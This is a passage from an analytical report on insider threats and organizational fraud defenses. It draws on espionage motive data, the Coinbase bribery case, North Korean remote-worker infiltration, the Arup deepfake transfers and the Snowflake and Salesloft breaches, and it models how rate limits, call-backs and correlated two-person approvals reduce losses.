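Controls on logins and resets keep outsiders from posing as employees, but they do nothing about a real employee who misuses access that the job requires. Insiders of this kind fall into four groups:

- Volunteers act alone or offer their access to criminals unprompted.
- Bribed insiders accept an offer from an outsider.
- Coerced insiders give in to a threat, such as the publication of private photographs.
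- Infiltrators get the job under a false identity.

The insider formula, Z = M × g × h × u, multiplies the number of people approached (M), the share who agree (g), the access each of them holds (h) and the share whose misuse goes undetected for long enough to matter (u). For bribery, M is the number of employees who receive an offer, while for coercion it includes only those the attacker can threaten with something, real or invented. For infiltrators, M is the number of job applications and g is the share that lead to a job, so the attacker has to deceive a recruiter. Volunteers come forward without being approached, so their number replaces M × g and depends little on how persuasive anyone else is.

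Court records and company statements often reveal h but rarely M or g. They can't reveal u, because uncaught insiders leave no cases to study.

### Motives in espionage cases

The longest record of why insiders betray an employer comes from espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses in those years. It was written for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research center on personnel security. Herbig used published sources to judge each person's only or main motive and grouped people by when their offenses began.

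| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 68 people who began spying before 1980 and for none of the 141 who began later. It played at least a minor part in 11 of the 209 cases. Even if the 141 later cases were a random sample of spies, coercion could still be the main motive for up to about 2% of spies.

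Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two kinds of leverage. Communist governments could threaten Americans' relatives in Eastern Europe until the Iron Curtain fell, and blackmailers could threaten to reveal that someone was gay until that became more widely accepted. New kinds of leverage could therefore reverse the decline, which doesn't show that people have become better at resisting threats. Herbig considers it conceivable, for example, that terrorists would coerce people by threatening violence.

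MICE, the best-known list of spies' motives, stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States. Herbig's cases suggest that coercion has been much rarer than its place on the list implies.

All of these people were caught, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the figures. Someone who acts under threat may do so only once and then keep quiet, so coerced spies may be underrepresented. But Herbig notes that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest, and claiming to have been threatened is an obvious way to do that. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University keeps a collection of insider cases that includes private companies, but it too contains only insiders who were discovered.

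Of the spies who began after 1990, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60% of the rest, and friends or family recruited the others, so professionals recruited only about a quarter of the total. Better persuasion could increase that share, but it would have less effect on people who contact an embassy on their own. The true share of volunteers may be lower, because someone who walks into an embassy is probably easier to catch than someone a professional approaches in private.

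Employees who act on their own initiative can also do great damage without a partner. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes an infrastructure engineer who deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the employer's servers. A court sentenced the engineer to 32 months in prison.

### Misuse among recorded breaches

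Verizon's annual count covers far more cases than the espionage study but has less detail on each. Privilege misuse, its category for employees who misuse their access, made up 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 7% in 2025 and 3%, or about 660 breaches, in 2026. The number of cases also fell, but less steeply than the share, because Verizon examined more breaches each year.

The category doesn't distinguish between motives, so it would include both a hospital clerk who looks up a neighbor's medical record out of curiosity and one who sells records to criminals. Verizon's figures by industry are even broader, because they also include breaches that insiders caused by mistake. Insiders caused 44% of breaches in public administration, 19% in healthcare and 1% in retail. Public administration has many misdirected letters and emails, but it is also the only industry Verizon covers in detail where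 privilege misuse was among the three most common types of breach.

Verizon's closest figure to a count of bribery is for the information industry, where about 1% of breaches, or roughly a dozen, involved more than one type of actor. These presumably include cases where an outsider worked with an employee. The true number could be higher, because when an employee sells a password, the records may look like ordinary credential theft.

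Help Net Security reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Coveware, a firm that helps extortion victims, described the rise in bribery as one of the year's most notable changes, with attackers offering employees money or cryptocurrency for credentials or remote access. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Verizon's falling share, because bribery could have grown quickly from a very low level while other kinds of misuse declined.

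### Bribes for support agents

The Coinbase case shows that attackers can reach valuable data through low-paid support workers. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, traced part of the theft to TaskUs, a Texas company that ran customer support for the exchange from Indore, India. One of their sources said TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. TaskUs identified two people who had illegally accessed customer information.

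In a video transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the attackers had been approaching overseas agents in search of "a weak link", which suggests that they approached more people than accepted. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore in January 2025. If those were the whole team and the attackers approached all of them, two acceptances would put g at 0.9%. If the attackers approached only the two who accepted, g would be 100%. The case is therefore almost no help in estimating how easily people accept bribes.

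The criminals obtained the records of more than 69,000 Coinbase customers. Coinbase estimated its own total cost, which is different from the criminals' income, at $180 million to $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. The company refused to pay the ransom, so the criminals had to make money by deceiving customers. One of the alleged hackers told Weiss and Roberts that the team that bribed the agents gave the data to others who specialized in such deception, and that the two groups agreed to split the proceeds.

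Coinbase caught the insiders fairly quickly. It found them by monitoring who opened customer records, according to its *Notice of Data Breach*. The theft dated back to December 2024, and TaskUs dismissed the team the following month. But monitoring couldn't retrieve records that the agents had already copied. Coinbase (2025) reported in a filing with US regulators that the ransom demand arrived on 11 May 2025, months after the dismissals. A former agent was arrested in India only that December, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Finding the culprit weeks later does little to reduce u when an insider can copy the data within minutes.

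### An offer to a BBC reporter

One failed bribery attempt is known in full because the criminals chose a journalist. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes being contacted on the chat app Signal in July 2025 by someone using the name Syndicate. Syndicate offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, and later raised the offer to 25%. Syndicate claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware group that US authorities say has hacked more than 300 victims, and promised a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

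Tidy consulted a senior editor and then played along for three days. The criminals asked about the BBC's network, sent code for him to run and set a deadline. When he stalled, his phone began receiving login prompts every minute or so. Approving any one of them would have let the criminals into his account. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access. The criminals apologized, said the offer still stood and deleted their account a few days later.

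The attackers seem to have mistaken Tidy for a technical employee with high-level access, which he didn't have. Even if he had accepted, h might have been small.

The deposit was also nearly 80 times the $700 that criminals typically ask for an ordinary login, and 42 times the $1,300 they ask for an administrator's. The insider's promised share, a quarter of the ransom, would be only about $35,000 for the median ransom in Verizon's data, which is less than the deposit. A deposit that large could make sense if the victim might pay tens of millions, as Syndicate expected the BBC to. It could also have been a bluff. Syndicate claimed that insiders had helped with attacks on a British healthcare company and a US emergency services provider, but a recruiter would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

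Poorly paid staff may accept much less. At TaskUs wages, $55,000 is six and a half to nine years' pay. The price of a bribe also doesn't have to reflect what the access is worth. Tidy mentions an IT worker in Brazil whom police arrested for selling a login to hackers. Police say the sale led to a loss of $100 million.

### Advertisements for insiders

Criminals also advertise for insiders. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 85 records from criminal forums and messaging platforms that the security company Intel 471 analyzed. In 45 records, criminals were trying to recruit insiders. In another 11, someone claimed to have insider access, and 12 advertised services that supposedly relied on an employee's help. Recruitment attempts were about twice as common as offers of access and services combined, but a sample of 85 can't show how large the market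 is or how many deals go through.

Some advertisers pay for each action, while others offer a share of the proceeds or a fee for introducing a suitable employee. Many of the arrangements address mistrust. Criminals propose escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered, or pay in stages. The supposed insider could be a swindler or a police officer, and a real employee might take the money and report the criminals.

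Transportation came up in 19 of the records, technology in 17 and telecommunications in 15. An employee who can reroute a shipment gives thieves goods to sell, so they don't need a ransom. An employee at a telephone company can move a customer's number to a criminal's SIM card, so a bribe there can defeat the callback check at another company's help desk.

### Workers hired under false identities

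North Korea has built a large infiltration scheme, mainly to earn wages for the government. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or purchased identities. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid accomplice keeps it running. The worker, who may be in China or Russia, then appears to log in from the United States. Investigators call a home with several such computers a laptop farm.

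On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, and the FBI said it had secured charges against 14 people. Agents had visited more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two Americans arrested had helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 US companies between 2019 and 2026.

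That comes to roughly $43,000 per company, less than a year's pay in many American IT jobs. Either most of the jobs ended quickly or prosecutors could trace only part of the earnings. But wages understate h, because these workers also get access to the data and systems their jobs require. The employer may also give them a security key.

The number of applications is unknown, so g can't be calculated. According to an FBI notice cited by Greig, the workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for as many jobs as possible and do the interviews. The scheme therefore used cheap human labor to reach many employers, and software that fills in applications and answers interview questions could help it reach more.

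Checks that require someone to be physically present are harder to pass with software, although the workers have found ways around them. The FBI says the workers pay Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints, take drug tests and host laptops, and look for places where they can meet people "facing financial stress". But each accomplice can cover only a few jobs and risks arrest. The 187 devices average fewer than five per Texas home that agents visited. At that rate, 10,000 workers would need more than 2,000 such homes, no matter how many job applications they could send with software.

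Some infiltrators turn to extortion when an employer discovers them. According to the FBI, they have threatened to leak company data and demanded payment under threat of violence. They have also sent accomplices to intimidate companies and people who hosted laptops. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused them of extortion when he announced new sanctions in October (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

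### Threats against employees

Most known threats against employees are meant to extort money rather than gain access. According to AHA's *FBI Flash Report TLP Clear* (2026), the Silent Ransom group steals a company's data, then phones the company's employees and clients to press it into negotiating. Another extortion group, SLSH, also steals data first, then threatens and harasses its victims in public Telegram chats (Krebs on Security, 2026).

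Attackers sometimes bluff. In *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning about the group, the FBI notes that criminals often use real or exaggerated claims of access to sensitive information. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*, quotes the same warning on embarrassing photographs and videos, which "frequently do not exist". An attacker who bluffs needs no compromising material and can write to any number of people.

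In September 2026 ShinyHunters said it had broken into the FBI's jobs portal and taken personal data on nearly all the bureau's employees. Experts told Tucker that the theft could expose agents and their families to extortion and to swatting, in which a false emergency call sends armed police to someone's home. A home address and a spouse's name make a threat of violence more believable, even if they aren't compromising in themselves. One break-in can supply such details for thousands of people.

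Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more, is the most familiar form of blackmail by strangers online. Malwarebytes' *Sexual predators targeting online accounts for intimate images, FBI warns* (2026) reports an August FBI warning that criminals are breaking into personal accounts to steal such images. They make large numbers of login attempts with passwords from old leaks, then sell or post what they find with the victim's name and contact details. Password theft can therefore give criminals material to blackmail an employee, even when the stolen account has no connection to the employer.

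It is much less clear how often such threats work, or what share of victims pay or report them. Police complaints leave out victims who stay silent, and shame makes people reluctant to answer surveys honestly.

Even good figures on sextortion would be an imperfect guide to whether an employee would betray an employer, because employees could give in more or less often than private victims. Paying a blackmailer is usually legal and private, while helping one into a company's systems could get the employee fired or imprisoned. Employees also have a security team that can help, which many private victims lack. But approving a login prompt requires no money up front, so it could be more tempting than paying a sum the victim doesn't have.

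### Whether coercion can scale

Coercion may well stay rare. The attacker needs something the target fears, and must make the threat believable and then guide a frightened person through the betrayal without losing control. Anyone approached might also report it. Bribery doesn't require leverage, but it can still take a lot of personal attention. In one of Herbig's cases, Tai Shen Kuo, who collected information for a Chinese official, paid a retired Air Force officer $800 to $1,500 each for 30 papers over more than a decade. Kuo befriended a second source, a Pentagon weapons analyst, with restaurant meals and gambling trips to Las Vegas.

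Automation weakens several parts of this argument. Software can research thousands of people and write to each one, as it did in the Braunschweig experiment. Public pages seldom contain anything compromising, but software could search a stolen mailbox for debts, affairs or photographs far faster than a person could. Software can also carry on many conversations at once and bluff when it finds nothing.

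Attacks on computer systems may also require much less handling of insiders than espionage does. Kuo's sources were useful because they kept supplying information for months or years. A ransomware gang may need an insider to approve only one login prompt, so the relationship could last a few days, as the criminals intended with Tidy.

Automation doesn't remove the risk that an employee will report the approach. Suppose that 1% of employees accept an offer or give in to a threat, and that 20% of those who refuse report it. Both rates are assumptions. If g is the acceptance rate, the expected number of refusals before the first acceptance is (1 − g)/g, or 99, which would produce about 20 reports.

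If an employer can stop the campaign as soon as one person reports it, what matters is whether an acceptance or a report comes first. Each approach leads to an acceptance with probability g and to a report with probability (1 − g) × r, where r is the share of refusals that people report. Refusals that nobody reports change nothing, so the chance that an acceptance comes first is

g / (g + (1 − g) × r)

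| Assumed acceptance rate | Assumed share of refusals reported | Reports per recruit | Chance of a recruit before any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 17% |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 3.8 | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 56% |

Better persuasion gets the attacker more recruits and leaves fewer people who refuse and could report the approach. Raising the acceptance rate from 1% to 20% multiplies the number of recruits by 20 and divides the number of reports per recruit by about 25.

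The formula assumes the attacker approaches one person at a time. Software could instead contact 1,000 employees of a large company within minutes. At the rates in the first example, 10 would accept the offer and about 200 would report it. The security team would know about the campaign that day, but not which 10 people had accepted. It could still warn everyone, require a second person's approval for sensitive actions and look for unusual downloads before the recruits did much damage.

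An attacker can avoid prompting many reports at one company by writing to one person at each of 100 companies. On average, that would still yield one recruit, while about 20 companies would each receive a single report and might dismiss it. Companies would have to share reports to notice the pattern. Even then, a report does less harm to an anonymous criminal abroad than to a spy who recruits in person. Tidy's report protected the BBC, but the recruiter only had to delete an account.

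A successful bribe also requires paying the employee, while a successful threat does not. If a message costs three cents, as in Braunschweig, 100 approaches cost $3, which is negligible next to a $55,000 bribe. Cheaper messages therefore hardly change the cost of bribing well-paid staff, but automation could lower the cost of coercion much more. An attacker can also combine the two methods by threatening to reveal a bribe that an employee has already taken.

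### Making it safe to report

An employer can't do much about what criminals offer, but it can influence r, the share of refusals that employees report. If r rose from 20% to 50% in the first example, the chance that criminals recruit someone before anyone reports an approach would fall from about 5% to 2%. Raising r requires employees to know whom to call and to believe that calling won't hurt them.

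Tidy could report the criminals' approach more easily than most employees could, because he had told an editor about the conversation from the start and covering cybercrime was his job. Another employee who had talked to criminals for three days might worry about looking like an accomplice. Even Tidy lost access to his email and every other work system until the BBC restored it. An employer can make losing access easier to accept by promising full pay and a temporary account with few permissions while the security team investigates.

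Blackmail victims need confidentiality above all. A manager who sets their pay is a poor choice to take their report, so the employer could name someone outside their chain of command or hire an outside service. The security team needs to know which accounts are at risk and what the attacker asked for, but it doesn't need to know the secret or see any evidence of it. Employers can also tell staff in advance that many blackmailers have no compromising material, which may make it easier to refuse their demands.

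Employees can also report online extortion to the FBI, which refers victims to Take It Down, a free service that helps remove sexual images from the internet (FBI, 2025). The service covers only images taken when the person was under 18, so it won't help most employees threatened with recent photographs.

An amnesty goes further by covering people who have already given in. A person who has approved one login for a blackmailer now has a second secret to hide, and fear of punishment keeps them under the attacker's control. Herbig describes a hidden-camera video in which the Pentagon analyst worried about going to jail if anyone learned he had shared a report. His fear was realistic, because of the 66 people in Herbig's most recent group whose sentences are known, only three avoided prison. Confessions still account for 24 of the 258 known ways spies came to light across all three periods,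 so some people come forward even without a promise of leniency.

If half of all recruits reported themselves before the attacker could use their access, u would fall by half. An amnesty could also make bribery less attractive to attackers, because an employee could take a deposit and then report the offer. Criminals who already insist on escrow would have even less reason to trust anyone who accepted.

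An amnesty may encourage employees to take risks they would otherwise avoid, so an employer could limit it to those who report within a day or two, hand over any money and haven't sold anything themselves. The employer can promise not to dismiss or sue them, but it usually can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them. These arguments rest on how people would plausibly respond to the incentives, not on trials of workplace amnesties.

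Some employers might also pay employees who report an attacker's approach. At the assumed rates, a hypothetical reward of $500 per confirmed approach would cost about $10,000 for each recruit the attacker would otherwise gain. That is little compared with Coinbase's losses, though a reward could tempt employees to stage approaches.

Making it safer for employees to report unwelcome approaches helps less against volunteers and infiltrators, who have none to report. Colleagues may notice something odd, and tips made up 22% of the known ways in which the most recent spies Herbig studied were discovered. But three-quarters of those spies had passed on information before anyone stopped them, so an employer also has to limit how much any one person can take.

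## Limits on what one account or employee can do

An employer can assume that attackers will eventually control some account, or that some employee will take a bribe, and limit the damage in advance. These limits lower v, the value of an account in the phishing formula, and h, the access each person holds in the insider formula. They don't depend on anyone spotting a lie, so they can work even against perfect persuasion, as long as the person persuaded can't also remove them.

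### Access to systems and records

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its job requires. A payroll clerk's login, for example, can open only payroll files, whether the clerk or an attacker is using it. This limits how much of an organization's data one login can open.

The cap fails when permissions are broader than the job requires. Employees who change jobs often keep their old access, and administrators need wide access to do their work. Suppose that each ordinary account in a company of 1,000 people can open 2% of the files, but ten administrators can open all of them. If 5% of people do what a caller asks, an attacker who calls all ten administrators has a 40% chance of gaining access to every file, and one who always persuades people needs only one call. The company can reduce this risk by granting administrators wide access only for a few hours at a time, or by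 dividing their access so that nobody can open every file.

Excessive permissions can also remain in place for months. In Verizon's data on suppliers' and contractors' cloud accounts, half of the MFA problems were fixed within a month, but fixing half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took almost eight months.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can move from one computer to others. Firewalls between parts of the company's network pass only approved traffic, so a computer at the reception desk can't contact the payroll server. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recommends this separation to keep ransomware from spreading. Separation fails if one administrator's login works in every part of the network, which may include the backups. It also does little to protect data in cloud services, which employees open over the internet.

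Some employees may need to open any customer's record, but they never need to open all of them. A support agent, for example, can't know which customer will call next, so the company can't use least privilege to restrict the agent to certain customers in advance. It can instead limit how many records each account opens per day. If the limit is L, the attacker controls m accounts and the company takes T days to notice, the attacker gets at most m × L × T records. With a limit of 100 a day, two agents would have needed 345 days to copy 69,000 customers' records, roughly the number stolen from Coinbase.

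An attacker can get around a daily limit by spreading the theft over many days or many accounts. A stricter version lets an agent open a customer's record only while that customer has an open request, but an attacker could then pose as customers and file requests. Neither version suits an analyst who has to process every customer's bill. There, a company can let software calculate totals from the whole database while limiting how many individual records anyone can export.

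The failed attack on Sophos shows that permissions can stop an intruder, but one case can't show how much these limits reduce losses on average. Measuring that would require comparing similar organizations with and without them.

### Delays and checks on payments

Limits on data don't help when an employee who is authorized to make payments sends money to a criminal. Getting an employee to do this is the usual aim of business email compromise, which cost victims more than any other type of crime reported to the FBI in 2025 except investment fraud.

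| Year | Complaints of business email compromise | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

These losses rose by only 3% in two years, while losses from all crimes reported to the FBI rose by two-thirds, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Better payment checks at companies may be part of the reason. But reporting is voluntary, and much of the overall increase may come from frauds that mainly target individuals. Complaints of investment fraud, for example, rose by 84%.

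One common control is for the company or its bank to hold any large transfer, or any first payment to a new account, for a day or two. This stops a fraud only if somebody discovers it before the hold ends.

The FBI's work with banks suggests how much money quick discovery can save. Its Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze money that victims have already sent. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email impersonated their attorneys. The real attorneys tried the receiving bank without success, but when the FBI asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account.

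The 58% probably overstates the chance of recovery for a typical victim. It covers only cases the team took on, which averaged about $298,000, more than twice the average loss from business email compromise. It also counts frozen money, which still has to be returned to the victim. The cases include account takeovers and technical support scams, but even if all the frozen money had come from business email compromise, it would equal only 22% of the losses reported for that crime.

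Attackers can avoid a delay on large transfers by splitting the money into smaller transfers. According to the FBI, an account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. A limit on the total a company sends to new accounts is harder to avoid than a limit on each transfer, but either limit can delay genuine payments.

A call-back check can catch payment fraud even when no one is suspicious. Whenever a supplier appears to send new bank details, an employee phones the supplier at a number already on file before the company pays anything to the new account. An attacker who has deceived the employee usually hasn't deceived the supplier's accountant, who says that the details haven't changed.

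The check fails if the employee calls a number given in the fraudulent message, or if the attacker has already changed the number on file or taken over the supplier's phone line. An employee who believes a payment is urgent may also skip the call. Payment software can prevent this by blocking payments to a new account until a different employee has recorded the confirmation.

In Oregon, a similar check worked after the money had been sent. In April 2025, a city government office wired more than $6 million to criminals. A month earlier, the FBI had asked for a freeze on the same receiving account because of a fraudulent house purchase in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. They were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. Nobody at the city office had to doubt the original message, but the banks checked only because an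 earlier victim had reported the account.

The FBI's totals can't show how many frauds such checks prevent, because a company that catches a false invoice before paying has no loss to report. The totals also don't separate victims that required call-backs from those that didn't. Insurers' claims records could help, since insurers often ask customers about their controls, but companies that adopt call-backs may be more careful in other ways.

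### When two people must approve

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. The payment system releases the money only after both have approved it from their own accounts, so one deceived or bribed employee can't send it alone. This adds less protection if the same deception works on both approvers.

Suppose the attacker deceives each approver with probability q. If the two outcomes are independent, the attacker deceives both with probability q². If they are correlated, the probability is

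q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, from 0 for independent judgments to 1 for judgments that always agree. Each outcome has variance q(1 − q), and multiplying this by ρ gives the covariance, the amount by which the joint probability exceeds q². With q = 0.1, the attacker deceives both approvers 1% of the time if their judgments are independent, and 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.045) if ρ = 0.5.

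We can get the same result by imagining that the two approvers share a single judgment with probability ρ and judge separately the rest of the time. The probability is then ρq + (1 − ρ)q², which is the same expression rearranged. This version also extends to three approvers:

| Correlation | Attacker deceives both of two | Attacker deceives all of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
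| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When the correlation between approvers' errors is 0.5, a third approver hardly helps, while lowering the correlation to 0.1 cuts the risk with two approvers by almost two-thirds. Correlation also limits the effect of training. If q is the probability that one approver is deceived and ρ is the correlation, a second approver leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)q of the original risk, which is never less than ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a second approver can therefore remove at most half of the risk, however hard the approvers are to deceive.

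Correlation also raises the risk in the earlier help-desk example, in which an agent and a manager each gave way 5% of the time. Over 50 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one reset rises from 12% if the two judgments are independent to 74% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

An attacker can deceive two approvers with one false story. They are likely to make the same mistake if they see the same evidence, such as a forwarded email with a false invoice attached. The second may also assume that the first has checked, or both may be reluctant to question an order that seems to come from a senior executive.

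A company can make two approvers less likely to make the same mistake by giving the second a separate source of information. For example, the second approver can check the bank details in the company's own records instead of the attached invoice, and phone the executive who supposedly ordered the payment. It also helps if the approvers report to different managers and the second doesn't see the first one's decision. If the software picks the second approver at random, the attacker doesn't know in advance whom to deceive.

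If an attacker can persuade anyone they reach, requiring two approvers helps only if the attacker can't reach one of them. As with outside applications, a fixed list is a stronger defense. Here, it would list the permitted receiving accounts, and neither approver could change it. Requiring a second approver also makes bribery harder, because the attacker has to recruit two people and the second may report the offer.

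### The Arup transfers

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but all of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the employee made 15 transfers totalling US$25.6 million to five bank accounts over a week.

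The participants on the call seemed to confirm one another. If five real colleagues each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a payment, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But the same attackers were behind every face on this call, so five confirmations were no more reliable than one. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believe the conference was a recording made from public video and audio. The attackers ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions through a messaging app.

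A second approver in the same office might not have helped. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that, according to police, the victim's colleagues were also deceived. The false executive had contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-on-one video calls. The attacker controlled all of these channels, so they only appeared to be separate. In its account, the Hong Kong Government doesn't say whether Arup required a second approval, so the case can't show that such a rule failed.

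Arup discovered the fraud about a week after the transfers, when the employee contacted headquarters in Britain. Contacting headquarters before the first payment would probably have prevented the whole loss. A one-day hold on each transfer would not have helped, because every hold would have expired before anyone checked. A two-week hold might have saved the money, but it would also have delayed Arup's genuine payments.

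A limit on payments to new accounts would have been less disruptive. If Arup had capped total payments to each new account at HK$1 million until someone completed a call-back, the five accounts could have received at most HK$5 million, or 2.5% of the actual loss. This assumes that Arup had never paid those accounts before.

Controls on logins and networks had no role in this case. Arup's chief information officer says in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the attackers compromised none of the company's systems. He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

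Hong Kong police suggest asking people on a video call to turn their heads or answer questions. A recording would fail that test, but a good live deepfake could pass it. The police also recommend checking by phone, which works no matter how good the video is, if the number comes from the company's own directory.

### When one weakness exposes many organizations

Even if each company limits what one account can do, an attacker can still steal a great deal by exploiting a weakness that many companies share. The thefts from customers of Snowflake in 2024 and Salesloft in 2025 show two ways this can happen.

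Attackers used stolen passwords, many of them taken from computers infected with infostealers, to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a service for storing and analyzing companies' data in the cloud. The US Justice Department found that they stole data from at least 165 organizations between February and October 2024 (Krebs, 2026, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*). In June 2024, the figure of 165 had referred to organizations that might have been exposed. Mandiant's chief technology officer said at the time that attackers had entered more than 100 organizations' accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

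The attackers still needed a working login for each customer, but the customers' accounts didn't require MFA. According to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, Mandiant also found that some passwords hadn't been changed for up to four years and that the accounts had no network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved internet addresses. About 80% of the accounts had previously had credentials exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, so changing those passwords would have made many of the stolen ones useless.

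Snowflake has since enforced MFA, which protects customers that would never have turned it on themselves. A supplier's default settings can therefore protect customers more effectively than warning each one.

Detection was slow as well. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that Mandiant started looking into stolen data on 19 April 2024, about two months after the Justice Department's starting date for the attacks. Without limits on exports, that was enough time to copy very large databases. Connor Moucka, the Canadian who pleaded guilty in August 2026, admitted stealing call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. Under a hypothetical limit of one million exported records a day, copying one record for each customer would take more than 100 days.

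The criminals made little money relative to the amount of data. The group received more than $2.5 million in ransom, according to KIRO 7's *‘Hiding behind a screen’* (2026). That averages about $15,000 for each of the 165 organizations, although not all of them paid.

The attackers who exploited Drift, Salesloft's chat application, stole tokens that opened the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organizations, by Google's estimate, so they didn't need a password for each customer. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

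The attackers then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and Snowflake tokens. Customers' support tickets and notes can contain such secrets, so attackers can use logins from one theft to commit another.

Google's account doesn't name a single missing control. MFA for employees wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because they used the tokens instead of logging in. The customers' databases could have accepted the tokens only from Drift's internet addresses, or limited how much Drift could export. Those restrictions would have had to be enforced outside Drift's systems, because an intruder inside those systems might have been able to remove them.

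Narrow permissions did limit one part of the attack. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attackers could have reached only accounts set up to work with Drift, not other accounts in the same companies.

Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily raise the average number of break-ins. If attackers have a 1% chance each year of entering each of 700 separate companies, they will enter seven a year on average. If they can enter all 700 through one supplier that is just as hard to enter, the average is still seven, but all 700 break-ins happen together, about once a century. However, attackers can choose their targets, and a supplier that gives access to 700 companies is worth far more effort than any one of them. If the extra effort raises the yearly chance of entering the supplier to 10%, the average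 rises to 70 companies a year.

In its 2026 report, Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from about 30% the year before. The share was 61% in manufacturing and 32% in healthcare. These figures cover suppliers of both services and software, so they don't show how often one stolen login gave access to several organizations. A single attack on a supplier can also noticeably affect the total. If Verizon counted each of the 700 Drift victims separately, they would make up about 3% of its breaches.

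Customers usually can't fix a supplier's security, but they can remove connections they no longer use and restrict the rest. If a company limits how many records a supplier's token can export in a day, the same limit applies to anyone who steals the token.

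## How often extortion is paid, and how much

Attackers can extort a company by locking it out of its own systems until it pays, or by copying its files and threatening to publish them. Many do both. A company with backups can restore locked files, but the attackers can still publish the copies they stole.

### Locked systems and stolen files

Ransomware attackers encrypt a company's files so that nobody can read them without a key, then offer to sell the key. A company with recent copies stored out of the attackers' reach can wipe the affected computers and restore its files without buying the key. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 66% of the organizations whose data attackers had encrypted said they used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier.

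Backups often fail when companies need them. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a review of late 2025 by Veeam, the backup company that owns Coveware, attributes two-thirds of all decisions to pay to missing or faulty backups. Veeam profits when companies worry about this, but some intruders do sabotage backups. They quietly change the settings, wait until the last good copies expire, and then encrypt the files. Even with good backups, a company may need four or five days to make sure the attacker has gone before it starts restoring.

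Even after paying for the decryption key, Coveware's clients take eight days on average to recover, and they may permanently lose files that were open during the attack. In a 2025 Veeam survey, only 10% of organizations that paid got back more than 90% of their data.

A company that pays for a decryption key can at least test it immediately, but when a company pays an attacker to delete stolen files, nobody can check whether the attacker kept another copy.

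### Seven years of Coveware's cases

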